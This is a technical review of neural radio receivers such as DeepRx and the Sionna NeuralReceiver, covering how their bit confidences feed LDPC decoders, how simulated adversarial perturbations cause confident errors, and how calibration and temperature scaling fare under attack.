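# Overconfident Inference in Neural Receivers Under Adversarial Input

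## What a neural receiver infers and how it states its confidence

A neural receiver is a trained neural network that turns a received radio signal into a confidence for each transmitted bit. In a phone or base station, it replaces several hand-designed algorithms. An error-correcting decoder then uses the confidences to reconstruct the message. Reliable communication therefore depends on how often the network infers the right bit and on whether its confidence is low when it is wrong.

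*DeepRx* (Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen, 2020) describes a convolutional network of the same name that a lot of later work builds on. *PARGAR* (2026), which proposes a graph-based receiver, still uses it as the neural baseline. Researchers also often test the NeuralReceiver in Sionna, NVIDIA's open-source simulator of radio links. Speed remains an obstacle on ordinary hardware. In *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, Elnashar (2026) measured about 24 milliseconds of computing time per slot for a public DeepRx model on an older graphics card, while a slot lasts one millisecond. Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* that the emerging 6G baseline reuses 5G's modulation and channel coding. If that holds, a neural receiver in a 6G network will feed much the same kind of decoder as one in a 5G network.

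### The path of one bit

In NVIDIA's Sionna tutorial *Neural Receiver for OFDM SIMO Systems*, the transmitter starts with 1,392 information bits. An encoder turns them into 2,784 coded bits using a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, the type of error-correcting code used for 5G data channels. The redundancy comes from parity checks, each of which requires a small group of coded bits to have an even sum.

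The modulator maps each pair of adjacent coded bits to one of four complex numbers, a scheme called quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK). 16-QAM, a denser scheme, maps four bits to one of sixteen numbers. Each resulting number, called a symbol, goes into one cell of a grid of 14 time steps by 128 frequencies. The transmitter sends the whole grid as a single waveform using orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM). Instead of data, some cells carry pilots, which are symbols whose values the receiver has in advance.

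On the way, reflections and movement multiply the symbol x by a complex number h, which varies from cell to cell, and noise n comes on top. The antenna receives

y = h·x + n.

A conventional receiver first estimates the channel. At each pilot cell, it compares what arrived with what the transmitter sent to get a rough value of h, then interpolates between pilots to cover the data cells. The equalizer removes the effect of h from each data symbol, accounting for the noise power. The demapper then compares the equalized symbol with the possible symbols and computes a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each bit. NVIDIA's *Reference PUSCH Receiver* groups these steps as the inner receiver. The outer receiver handles descrambling and LDPC decoding, then tests a checksum on the decoded block.

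DeepRx, the public DeepRx model that MathWorks distributes, and the Sionna NeuralReceiver all replace channel estimation, equalization and demapping but leave the decoder unchanged. DeepRx takes in the whole grid, the pilot values and rough channel estimates at the pilot cells, passes them through eleven convolutional blocks, and outputs one LLR per bit per cell. Later versions change the internal architecture but keep the same inputs and outputs. *Input-Correlated Supervision Noise Limits the Benefits of OTA Training for Learned Receivers* (2026) uses a variant with different convolutional blocks that also outputs LLRs without an explicit intermediate channel estimate. An engineer who doubts a result therefore has fewer intermediate quantities to inspect than in a conventional receiver.

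In exchange, the network can use the data symbols as well as the pilots to estimate the channel. Honkala and colleagues attribute most of DeepRx's advantage to this. In their simulations, DeepRx needed roughly 2 dB less signal than a practical conventional receiver with two pilot symbols. Elnashar, however, compared the public model with a conventional receiver in sixteen simulated scenarios and found a clear gain in only three and a tie in ten.

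### The log-likelihood ratio

The LLR is the logarithm of the odds of one bit value against the other. Its sign is the decision and its size is the confidence. The simplest case shows where it comes from. Let the transmitter send x = +1 for a bit of 0 and x = −1 for a bit of 1, equally often, and let the receiver observe y = x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The density of y for a given x is

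p(y | x) = exp(−(y − x)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

Since both values were equally probable beforehand, the odds after observing y are simply the ratio of the two densities. The square root cancels, and the logarithm leaves the difference between the exponents:

LLR = [(y + 1)² − (y − 1)²] / 2σ² = 4y / 2σ² = 2y/σ².

With σ² = 0.25 and y = 0.9, the LLR is 7.2, so the probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^−7.2), or about 99.93%. A received value of 0.05, close to the midpoint, gives an LLR of 0.4 and a probability of about 60%. The LLR depends on the noise variance as much as on the observation. With y = 0.9 and σ² = 1, it falls to 1.8, which gives a probability of about 86%.

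For larger constellations, the demapper replaces each density with a sum over all symbols that carry that bit value. NVIDIA's *Neural Demapper Training and TensorRT Export* works through a 16-QAM symbol for the bits 0001. Sionna reverses the sign, so a positive LLR there favours a 1. The four LLRs are −15.9, −30.4, −0.6 and 7.2. All four signs are right, but the third bit has only about a 64% probability of being 0, because noise had pushed the symbol almost onto the boundary between two neighbours.

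### Why the decoder needs the size

A decoder that used only the signs would treat those four bits alike. LDPC decoders typically run belief propagation, which passes LLRs back and forth between bits and parity checks over several rounds. Each check computes, for each of its bits, what the other bits in the group imply about it. For two other bits with LLRs a and b, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, give the rule, the "boxplus" operation:

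a ⊞ b = 2 artanh( tanh(a/2) · tanh(b/2) ).

The result never exceeds the smaller of the two inputs in magnitude. For each bit, the decoder then adds the messages from that bit's checks to the receiver's LLR.

Suppose a check joins three bits that are all 0, so every LLR should be positive under the +1/−1 convention above. One bit has an LLR of 3 and another comes from a damaged symbol. If the receiver gives the damaged bit an LLR of 0, the product in the formula is zero, so the check neither helps nor harms the third bit. If the receiver gives it −7.2, the check contributes −2.99 to the third bit's LLR, which is almost the good bit's full LLR with the wrong sign.

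The damaged bit is also harder to repair. Suppose two other checks contribute +2 and +1.5 to it. If it starts at 0, it ends at +3.5, which is correct. If it starts at −7.2, it ends at −3.7, which is still wrong and still fairly confident, and the error goes out again to other checks in the next round.

LLRs that are large where they should be small do more damage than LLRs that are all wrong by the same factor. NVIDIA notes that the widely used min-sum decoder tolerates LLRs that are all too large or too small. It replaces the boxplus rule with the product of the signs times the smaller magnitude, so doubling every LLR doubles every message and changes no decision.

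### Posterior, prior and likelihood

In statistical terms the two bit values are hypotheses, and the LLR is a compact way of writing the posterior: the probability of each hypothesis given the observed signal, under a stated prior and noise model. The prior P(x) is the probability before the signal arrives, one half for each value in the example. The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability density of the observed signal if x were true. Bayes' rule combines them:

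P(x | y) = p(y | x) · P(x) / p(y).

The denominator, called the evidence, sums the numerator over every hypothesis. For one bit, the sum has two terms. Lauinger, Buchali and Schmalen (2022) point out in *Blind Equalization and Channel Estimation in Coherent Optical Communications Using Variational Autoencoders* that for a sequence of symbols, the number of terms grows exponentially with the sequence's length. The 1,392 QPSK symbols in the Sionna example would need 4^1392 terms. If the channel is unknown, the receiver must also average over all possible values of h. Practical receivers therefore use an approximation Q to the true posterior P.

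The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) compares the true distribution of a bit given the signal, P, with the distribution the receiver outputs, Q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes which errors count most. If the signal leaves a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, an output log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of 1 gives a divergence of 0.12 nats, and an LLR of 7.2 gives 2.9 nats.

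### Two routes to an approximate posterior

Neural receivers such as DeepRx learn from labelled signals. A simulator draws random bits, passes them through random channels and noise, and gives the network the received grid and the true bits. The training loss for each bit b is the cross-entropy, −ln Q(b | y), where Q(b | y) is the probability the network gave to the bit actually sent. The loss is 0.69 for an undecided output and 7.2 for a wrong output with an LLR of size 7.2, so training discourages the same confident errors that hurt the decoder. Honkala and colleagues generated 500,000 transmission intervals this way, using six channel models for training and four others for validation.

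Training on single right answers yields probabilities because of how the average loss splits. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis (2020), in *End-to-end Learning for OFDM*, show, in slightly different notation, that

average loss = H(b | y) + average over y of D(P‖Q).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with an ideal receiver. It depends only on the transmitter and the channel, so any reduction in the loss brings the network's posterior closer to the true one. *A Neural Receiver for 5G NR Multi-user MIMO* (Cammerer, Aït Aoudia and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equivalence for a receiver that separates several users at once.

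The average is taken over signals from the simulator, so a network can bring its average gap from the true posterior close to zero while staying far from the true posterior on signals that the simulator almost never produces. Randomizing the training channels, as Cammerer and colleagues do with user positions and speeds, widens the range of signals, but the average still depends on the simulator. There is also no direct check on individual outputs. Honkala and colleagues had no formula for the ideal LLRs under their channel models, so they used the error rate after decoding as a proxy for LLR quality.

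Variational inference, the other route, needs no labels. It starts from an explicit formula for the likelihood and a family of simple distributions, and searches the family for the member Q closest to the posterior. The distance itself contains the intractable evidence, but an identity gets around that:

ln p(y) = D(Q‖P) + ELBO.

The left side does not depend on Q, so raising the ELBO (evidence lower bound) must lower the divergence. The ELBO is the average log-likelihood under Q, which is higher when Q explains the signal well, minus the divergence of Q from the prior. Lauinger and colleagues used the ELBO to build an equalizer for optical fibre that adapts using only the received samples, estimating the channel response and noise variance as it does so. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume Gaussian noise and treat the symbols as independent given the signal.

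Both routes can use a neural network, since one version of that equalizer is a convolutional network, but they rely on different assumptions. Cross-entropy training needs a simulator whose signals resemble the real ones, but no formula for the noise. Variational inference relies on a formula for the noise and on the chosen family of distributions. The two methods also minimize the KL divergence with its arguments in opposite orders.

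### Uncertainty about bits and uncertainty about weights

A network with fixed weights already outputs a posterior over bits. Bayesian deep learning adds a second distribution, the weight posterior, which describes how plausible different weight settings are given the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware and Reliable Neural MIMO Receivers via Modular Bayesian Deep Learning* (Raviv, Park and colleagues, 2023) draws several settings from such a distribution, runs the receiver with each and averages the outputs.

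More training data narrows the weight posterior but does not make a symbol halfway between two constellation points any less doubtful. Raviv and colleagues were concerned with receivers that retrain on a handful of pilots whenever the channel changes. Conventional training on so little data tends to produce overconfident decisions, which later stages of the receiver take as input with no indication that they are unreliable.

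### Attacks and silent errors

An adversarial perturbation is a size-limited change to the input, chosen to damage the output. At a receiver, it is a signal δ added to the noise, so that y = h·x + n + δ. Its size is expressed as the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the perturbation's power divided by the wanted signal's power, in decibels. At −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, and at −20 dB it has a hundredth. The usual measure of damage is the block error rate (BLER), the share of coded blocks that the decoder gets wrong.

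In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and uses them to compute the most harmful δ. The strongest attacker that Saini and colleagues consider also knows the exact channel. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs δ for one case and applies it unchanged to another. Saini and colleagues apply it to a new realization of the channel, while other work on adversarial examples often applies it to a different network.

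The receiver outputs one LLR per bit and nothing to indicate whether the signal resembled its training data, so an LLR of 7.2 looks the same whether it came from a clean symbol or from one that an attacker has shifted. Elnashar documented a failure without an attacker, in which the public DeepRx model received a pilot layout that 5G permits but that was absent from its training data. Every block failed at signal-to-noise ratios from 4 dB upward, while the LLR magnitudes stayed in their normal range. At high signal-to-noise ratios, the model gave the wrong value a probability above 80% for about 7% of the bits. The checksum can expose a failed block, but only after the decoder has run, and it does not identify which LLRs were wrong. An attacker tries to cause the same confident errors deliberately, in a configuration where the receiver otherwise works well.

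## What adversarial signals do to neural receivers

A small designed signal can make a neural receiver lose blocks it would decode correctly under random noise of the same power. The most direct evidence comes from Saini and colleagues, who attacked two receivers in a simulated 5G uplink, the link from a phone to a base station.

### Two receivers and a power budget

The two receivers were the Sionna NeuralReceiver, with about 4.86 million trainable parameters, and a shortened DeepRx with seven blocks and about 0.64 million parameters. Both had two antennas and used the same QPSK grid and LDPC code as NVIDIA's Sionna tutorial. A standard decoder then ran ten rounds of belief propagation on the network's LLRs.

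The perturbation has one complex value for each of the 14 × 128 cells at each antenna, 3,584 in all. With the signal's average power set to one per cell, the limit is

‖δ‖² ≤ 3584 · 10^(PSR/10),

where ‖δ‖² is the perturbation's total energy. All the experiments used a single noise level, with the energy per information bit 5 dB above the noise density. The noise then has about a third of the signal's power, so a perturbation at −10 dB is itself only about a third as strong as the noise the receiver already copes with.

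For comparison, Saini and colleagues also added a random Gaussian signal with the same total energy. Any jammer can cause as much damage as this random signal, so the useful measure is how much more damage a designed signal causes.

### Why attacks through the decoder failed

An attacker wants wrong bits after decoding, so the natural objective is the cross-entropy of the decoded bits. Saini and colleagues wrote the ten decoding rounds as ten layers of a network, which let them compute the gradient, or how a small change in each received value affects the cross-entropy. They moved the perturbation along this gradient, using one step in one version and a hundred in another. Neither version did noticeably better than the random signal. Up to a PSR of −8 dB, none of the three signals changed the BLER, and at 0 dB all three made nearly every block fail.

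That looks like robustness, but the gradient was too small to guide the search. Part of the explanation is the boxplus rule. The slope of a ⊞ b with respect to the LLR a is

tanh(b/2) · (1 − tanh²(a/2)) / (1 − tanh²(a/2) · tanh²(b/2)).

For a = 12 and b = 6, the slope is about 0.0025, because the outgoing message follows the less certain input and hardly responds to the more certain one. The gradient through ten rounds multiplies such slopes together. On the NeuralReceiver, the size of the loss gradient was about 10⁻³ after one round and about 10⁻⁷ by the fifth. On DeepRx, it was about 10⁻⁹ by the fourth.

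Saini and colleagues attribute this decay to saturation in the boxplus rule. The cross-entropy also flattens, because its slope is the probability the decoder still assigns to the wrong value, about 10⁻⁷ at an LLR of 16. LLRs usually grow from round to round, so these measurements do not separate the two causes. Both arise after the neural receiver and do not make the receiver itself less sensitive.

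A small gradient means only that tiny changes to the signal barely affect the loss. A larger change within the power budget may still cause a block error. This is called gradient masking, and one symptom is that a gradient attack with a hundred steps does no better than one with a single step.

Saini and colleagues then tried two other objectives. The first sums the loss after every decoding round, so that the early rounds supply a usable gradient. The second uses only the LLRs that the network passes to the decoder. It adds a penalty for every coded bit whose LLR does not favour the correct value by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%. With the same receivers and power, both objectives raised the BLER by one to four orders of magnitude compared with the attack through the whole decoder.

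### Results on new channels

When Saini and colleagues tested each perturbation on the channel they had designed it for, nearly every block failed at every PSR from −12 to 0 dB. This attacker is unrealistically strong because the design uses the exact channel, the transmitted codeword and even the noise sample, which nobody could know in advance.

The transfer test, on channel realizations not used in the design, is more informative. On the NeuralReceiver, the attack on the LLRs made half the blocks fail at a PSR of about −10 dB. The attack on all decoding rounds needed about −5 dB. Random noise needed about −1.5 dB, roughly seven times the power of the LLR attack. Reaching the same failure rate on DeepRx took 1 to 3 dB more in each case. The table gives the BLER in the transfer test at two perturbation strengths.

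| Receiver | Objective of the attack | −12 dB | −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | All decoding rounds | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
| NeuralReceiver | LLRs before the decoder | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | All decoding rounds | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | LLRs before the decoder | 0.03 | 0.72 |

At low power, the attack on all decoding rounds depends heavily on the channel it was made for. The attack on the LLRs transfers much better to other channels. Saini and colleagues attribute this to its energy being concentrated on the time steps that carry pilots, which stay in the same place regardless of the channel. Disturbing the pilots probably corrupts the network's implicit channel estimate, and therefore many data symbols at once.

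This also complicates the comparison with random noise, which was spread evenly over the grid. The power limit applies to the whole grid, so a perturbation at −10 dB overall that fell entirely on two of the fourteen time steps would have 70% of the signal's power there. Some of the adversarial signal's advantage may therefore come from where its energy falls rather than from its detailed shape. Noise confined to the pilots would have been a useful additional baseline.

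The transfer attacker still has the network's weights, and the new channels come from the same statistical model as the old ones. The test also did not include a conventional receiver. Conventional receivers depend on pilots too, so the results do not show that neural receivers are more fragile.

### Networks that replace the decoder

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, attacked the next stage of the chain, the decoder. They tested ECCT and CrossMPT, two transformer networks that replace the conventional decoder, on short codes of 49 to 128 bits. The simulated channel added only Gaussian noise, with no fading, and there was no neural receiver in front of the decoder.

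On clean signals, the networks often beat classical decoders. At 6 dB with a 49-bit LDPC code, CrossMPT failed on one frame in 50,000. A random perturbation raised that to one in 9,800, a single fixed perturbation added to every frame raised it to one in 640, and a perturbation designed for each received signal raised it to one in 26.

Lei and colleagues also designed perturbations against ECCT and fed them to other decoders. The table shows how many frames each decoder processed per failure, for a 121-bit LDPC code at 6 dB.

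| Decoder | Clean | Random perturbation | Perturbation designed for ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT (neural) | 11,000 | 3,600 | 17 |
| CrossMPT (neural) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 55 |
| Min-sum (classical) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product (classical) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

The two networks evidently share a weakness that the classical decoders lack. This does not establish that the classical decoders are robust, because they were tested only on perturbations made for a network. A gradient attack aimed at them would need care, since Saini and colleagues found that the gradient disappeared in belief propagation.

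The size of the perturbations is uncertain. The stated formula limits their norm to a thousandth of the received signal's, which is −60 dB in power, but in the text the limit is a thousandth of the signal's energy, or −30 dB. Neither figure fits the random-noise column well. Even at −30 dB, a random perturbation would raise the noise power by only about half a percent, yet ECCT's failures tripled. For comparison, going from 6 dB to 5 dB raises the noise by 26% and multiplies ECCT's failures by about 80. The contrast between designed and random perturbations of equal size is more reliable than the claim that such small perturbations do so much harm.

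### Learned transmitter-receiver pairs

In an autoencoder system, one network designs the transmitted signal and another recovers the message, and the two train together. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, used small systems with 8, 16 or 64 possible messages. A "block" in their results is one message of three to six bits, and the systems have no separate LDPC decoder.

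They looked for a single perturbation that would cause errors whichever message was sent, using an evolutionary search that improves a population of candidates by trial and selection. At a PSR of −2 dB, the perturbation gave the 16-message system a BLER of around 0.2, against about 0.009 for random jamming. In a separate test at −6 dB, they designed a perturbation on one network and applied it to four others. The BLER rose from about 0.025 to between 0.074 and 0.080 on three networks of the same broad type, and from 0.024 to 0.087 on a convolutional one. An attacker can therefore do some damage without the target's weights, although far less than Saini and colleagues did with the weights.

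Ho and colleagues also measured how much an attack's apparent success depends on the noise it was tuned on. The perturbation their search selected seemed to cause errors 68% of the time during the search, but caused them 24% of the time on fresh noise. This gap is a reason to discount results in which an attacker designs and tests a perturbation on the same noise.

In *Intelligent Disruption*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated four attackers, each with 16 antennas and its own target receiver. The attackers tried to cause errors while keeping the received waveform close to the clean one. The paper's method, which adapts the perturbation to the attacker's channel, had a higher success rate than five alternatives and varied less as the channels changed. It assumes that the attackers are synchronized and have a great deal of information, including the receivers' positions and estimates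 of every attack channel.

### What the attacker's own channel changes

Saini and colleagues add the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas and assume perfect timing and frequency synchronization. They present the result as a vulnerability of the receiver model, not as a realizable over-the-air attack. A real attacker transmits some signal ρ, which passes through a channel g of its own:

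y = h·x + n + g·ρ.

This gives the attacker less freedom. An attacker with one antenna chooses one value per cell, and g then determines what arrives at both of the receiver's antennas. In the 5G simulation, that would leave 1,792 free values instead of 3,584. The receiver may also be able to estimate g and use it to suppress the interference.

The attacker must also predict g. If its phase estimate is wrong by an angle φ, only a fraction cos φ of the perturbation's amplitude points in the intended direction. That fraction is half at 60° and zero at 90°, and beyond 90° the perturbation pushes the opposite way. The attacker needs accurate timing too. On a 128-subcarrier grid, arriving 1/128 of a symbol late rotates the phase by 360° across the band, so the perturbation pushes in the intended direction on some frequencies and the opposite direction on others. An attacker can look for perturbations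 that tolerate these errors, but must accept a weaker attack.

Researchers have dealt with these constraints in stages. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) found that attacks stayed effective with channel effects beyond Gaussian noise. Its target was a network that identifies the modulation scheme but doesn't recover bits. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the signal being sent. They trained a generator to produce many different perturbations, because a defender can learn and subtract a single fixed one. Their attack raised the BLER by four orders of magnitude at −6 dB against an autoencoder system already trained to resist attacks. They also reported the first attacks on neural detection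 of OFDM signals, which increased bit errors ninefold. *AIR* (2023) modelled an attack on a network called DeepReceiver through the attacker's own channel, and limited both the perturbation's power and its peak-to-average power ratio.

Many studies omit the attacker's channel. Jiang and colleagues list 17 earlier studies, four of which include it, and warn that fading on that path can greatly weaken an attack. Ho and colleagues simulated fading, channel-estimation errors, timing and frequency offsets, and extra path loss. Their transferred perturbations increased the BLER under all these conditions, but by less when the path loss was strong. These results, like those of Jiang and colleagues and Saini and colleagues, come from simulation, and Ho and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work. The half-failure point of −10 dB is therefore best read as a measure of the network's sensitivity,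 and the power a real transmitter would need is unknown.

### How confident errors spread through the decoder

A single confident error can reverse the message a parity check sends to a bit. Whether the reversed message flips a correct bit depends on that bit's other checks.

Take a bit that the receiver got right, with an LLR of +3, where positive is correct. It belongs to three parity checks, each joining it to two other bits. In two of the checks, one neighbour is right at +3 and the other is confidently wrong at −7.2. In the third, both neighbours are right at +3. By the boxplus rule, each of the first two checks sends −2.99 and the third sends +2.31. The bit's new LLR is

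3 − 2.99 − 2.99 + 2.31 ≈ −0.7.

The receiver got this bit right, but the decoder then flipped it. If the two wrong neighbours had each had an LLR of only −0.5, each of their checks would have sent −0.45, and the bit's final LLR would have been about +4.4.

The two confident errors then begin to affect bits that share no check with them. A bit sends each check its own LLR plus the messages from its other checks. In the next round, our bit sends 3 − 2.99 − 2.99, or about −3, to its third check, where the receiver had decided every bit correctly. If the other two bits in that check still send +3, each gets back a message of about −2.3, which pushes it toward the wrong value.

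Confident errors do not always add up this way. Two errors in the same check cancel in the product of signs, and correct bits with large LLRs or many good checks can outweigh the bad messages. To succeed, an attack has to produce enough confident errors in enough different checks.

*Deep Learning for Joint Narrowband Interference Cancellation and Soft Demodulation* (Kavvousanos, Catthoor and Paliouras, 2026) describes the same mechanism without an attacker or a neural receiver. In its simulations, a conventional demapper is designed for Gaussian noise but receives interference left over from imperfect cancellation. It treats some of the leftover spikes as clear symbols and gives them extreme LLRs. The paper argues that these outliers lock the decoder into a wrong solution, so block errors persist even when the Gaussian noise is very weak.

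### What block errors leave unknown

A block can fail whether or not the receiver is overconfident, and an attack can bring the BLER close to one either way. It could push most LLRs towards zero, correctly indicating low confidence, and the decoder would fail for lack of information. It could also leave most LLRs intact and make a minority confidently wrong.

The attack on the LLRs favours the second outcome to some extent. Its objective keeps growing as a wrong LLR becomes larger, so the attack can increase it by making an existing error more confident as well as by weakening a correct decision. Saini and colleagues report only the BLER, but a histogram of the LLRs under attack, with each sign set relative to the true bit, would show which kind of failure dominates.

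Searches found no study that measured the calibration of a receiver's LLRs under deliberate attack. The closest measurement concerns an accidental shift in the channel. In *Learning During Detection*, Obeed and Jian (2026) trained a neural receiver whose LLRs were well calibrated on familiar channels, then moved it to channels with much longer echoes. Its expected calibration error, an average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, grew 23-fold, and its LLRs were about 50% larger than the evidence supported. The 50% figure is an aggregate over all the LLRs, so it doesn't show how many bits were confidently wrong, which matters most for decoding.

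## Calibration, attacks on confidence, and what rescaling can repair

A receiver is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(decision correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

An LLR of magnitude 7.2 means a 99.93% probability that the bit decision is correct. If the receiver is calibrated, about 7 in 10,000 decisions with that LLR magnitude should be wrong.

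Confidence is continuous, so no finite sample can test this equation at every p. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets around that by sorting the n predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. The maximum calibration error takes the largest gap instead of the average.

Equal-width probability bins are poorly suited to measuring the calibration of LLRs. With fifteen such bins between 0 and 1, every LLR above about 2.6 falls in the top bin. Reporting an LLR of 16 when it should be 6 changes the stated probability by only a quarter of a percentage point. This barely affects the ECE, but it makes the bit much harder for a decoder to correct if it is wrong.

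### A property of many inputs

Calibration, accuracy and robustness can each occur without the other two. A receiver that is right on 60% of bits and always assigns 60% confidence is calibrated, but it is not accurate, and it is not robust if a small perturbation can flip its decisions. A second receiver is right on 99% of clean bits but assigns 99.99% confidence, and its decisions are just as easy to flip, so it is accurate but neither calibrated nor robust. A third outputs an LLR of +7.2 for every bit, regardless of the received signal. It is perfectly robust because no perturbation can change its output, but it is neither accurate nor calibrated, since it is right half the time with 99.93% confidence.

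Guo and colleagues define calibration using a probability over a distribution of inputs, so a single bit, which is either right or wrong, can't be called calibrated. This matters under attack because the average over all inputs can look acceptable even when the receiver is badly miscalibrated on a small group of them.

Suppose a receiver is 90% confident in every prediction and right 90% of the time. An attacker then alters 5% of the inputs so that the receiver gets all of them wrong, while its confidence stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 4.5 points. On the attacked inputs, the gap is 90 points. The maximum calibration error doesn't reveal this larger gap; it is also 4.5 points, because every prediction falls in the same bin.

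The average can even be zero. If the receiver had been slightly underconfident on clean inputs, with 90% confidence and 94.7% accuracy, the same attack would lower its overall accuracy to 90%. The receiver would then be perfectly calibrated over the mixture of clean and attacked inputs, even though it would still be 90% confident in each of its errors on attacked inputs.

### Temperature scaling

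The most common repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every bit's LLR by the same positive number T. With T = 2, an LLR of 7.2 becomes 3.6, and the implied probability falls from 99.93% to about 97.3%. Scaling doesn't change the sign of any LLR, so every bit decision stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

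An engineer chooses T by running the trained receiver on fresh signals whose bits are known and finding the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. T then stays fixed in use. If every LLR in the set had size 7.2 and 2.7% of the decisions were wrong, the fit would give T = 2, because the receiver's confidence would then be 97.3%, matching its accuracy.

The fit is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best T, the observed loss equals the expected loss under the rescaled probabilities. They also point out that if the calibration set contains no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit makes the model infinitely confident. A receiver tested briefly on a strong signal could easily produce such a set. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents the infinite confidence.

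Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes a decision. An alternative such as Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the LLR, can change decisions, but only by pushing all bits toward the same value. This does not help correct errors when zeros and ones are equally common.

### What a decoder gains from rescaling

The effect of a common factor depends on the decoder. Sum-product decoding, which is belief propagation with the exact boxplus rule, is sensitive to scale. Doubling two inputs from 1.5 to 3 raises the message from 0.86 to 2.31, a factor of 2.7. If all the LLRs are too large, the parity checks gain too much influence relative to each bit's own LLR, and dividing by the right T restores the balance. *Density Evolution and Functional Threshold for the Noisy Min-Sum Decoder* (2014) lists sensitivity to the noise estimate among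 the practical disadvantages of belief propagation.

Wrong scaling can cause a large performance loss. *What does a learned post-equalizer correct in AFDM* (2026) simulates a learned receiver for an alternative to OFDM, with a distorting power amplifier and phase noise but no attacker. In one comparison, the LLRs came from a formula that counted only half the noise at the receiver's input and ignored the distortion. The learned receiver then needed 16.33 dB instead of 10.82 dB to reach the same error rate. Scaling the LLRs by the error variance measured at each receiver's output avoided this loss.

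Rescaling by a common factor does not improve min-sum decoding, because the factor does not change the decoder's decisions. The same is true of the improved version in *Self-Corrected Min-Sum decoding of LDPC codes* (2008).

Scaling factors that differ between bits, unlike a single common factor, change the relative magnitudes of the LLRs. *BICM Performance Improvement via Online LLR Optimization* (2013) fits a separate factor for each bit position in the constellation, using the decoder's own decisions in place of known bits. This increased the achievable data rate only slightly. If an attack made the decoder's decisions wrong, the factors would also be fitted to the wrong bits.

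### A clean temperature under attack

Guo and colleagues state the assumption behind all these methods, that the calibration data and later inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker deliberately violates it. A temperature fitted on clean signals does not change under attack, so it scales down the logits of attacked bits by the same factor as those of all other bits.

In the 90% example, the receiver was already calibrated on clean inputs, so fitting on them gives T = 1 and temperature scaling changes nothing. Fitting on the mixture of clean and attacked inputs gives T = 1.24, which lowers every probability from 90% to 85.5%. The ECE on the mixture is now zero, but the receiver is still 85.5% confident in its decision on each attacked input and has become underconfident on the clean ones. A temperature fitted only on the attacked inputs could at best push their LLRs toward zero.

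The decoder example from the previous section shows how little a common discount changes. There, two confidently wrong neighbours moved a correct bit's LLR from +3 to about −0.7. With T = 2, the bit's own LLR and the messages from its three checks add up to

1.5 − 1.39 − 1.39 + 0.86 ≈ −0.4,

and the bit still flips. It survives the first round only once T is between 4 and 5. At T = 5, however, the message from the good check has dropped from 77% of the bit's own LLR to 28%, so the decoder has also lost much of its ability to correct ordinary errors. In min-sum decoding the four terms are 3, −3, −3 and 3, which cancel at any temperature. Other corrections meet a similar limit, since an adjustment of bounded size cannot reverse an LLR larger than the bound.

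An accidental shift is easier to deal with if the receiver can detect it. When Obeed and Jian moved their receiver to channels with longer echoes, the best temperature rose from 0.97 to 1.48. They then retrained the network, using pilots hidden from its input as known bits. After 500 updates, the best temperature was 0.99, and the rate of usable information per coded bit had risen from 0.592 to 0.685. Dividing the LLRs by 1.48 instead would have corrected the average confidence but none of the wrong decisions.

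The hidden pilots also let the receiver estimate its own loss. An interval computed from them contained the loss over the whole grid in 96.8% of cases, against a target of 95%. This estimate is useful for detecting changes that affect both pilots and data. An attack concentrated on the data cells might leave the pilot loss low, but Obeed and Jian did not test such an attack. Checks on the number, format and size of the LLRs are weaker still, since the silent failures that Elnashar documented pass them all.

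### Attacks that leave the decision unchanged

Most attacks are designed to change a decision, but Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, changed the confidence of image classifiers while keeping every predicted label the same. They tested four versions. The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the top two classes, and the overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class. The maximum miscalibration attack combines them, lowering confidence where the classifier is right and raising it where it is wrong. The random attack moves the confidence for each image to a randomly chosen level.

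The main experiments used Square Attack, an algorithm that needed no access to the network's weights. It tried a change to the image, queried the classifier, and kept the change if it improved the objective without altering the label. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
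|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |

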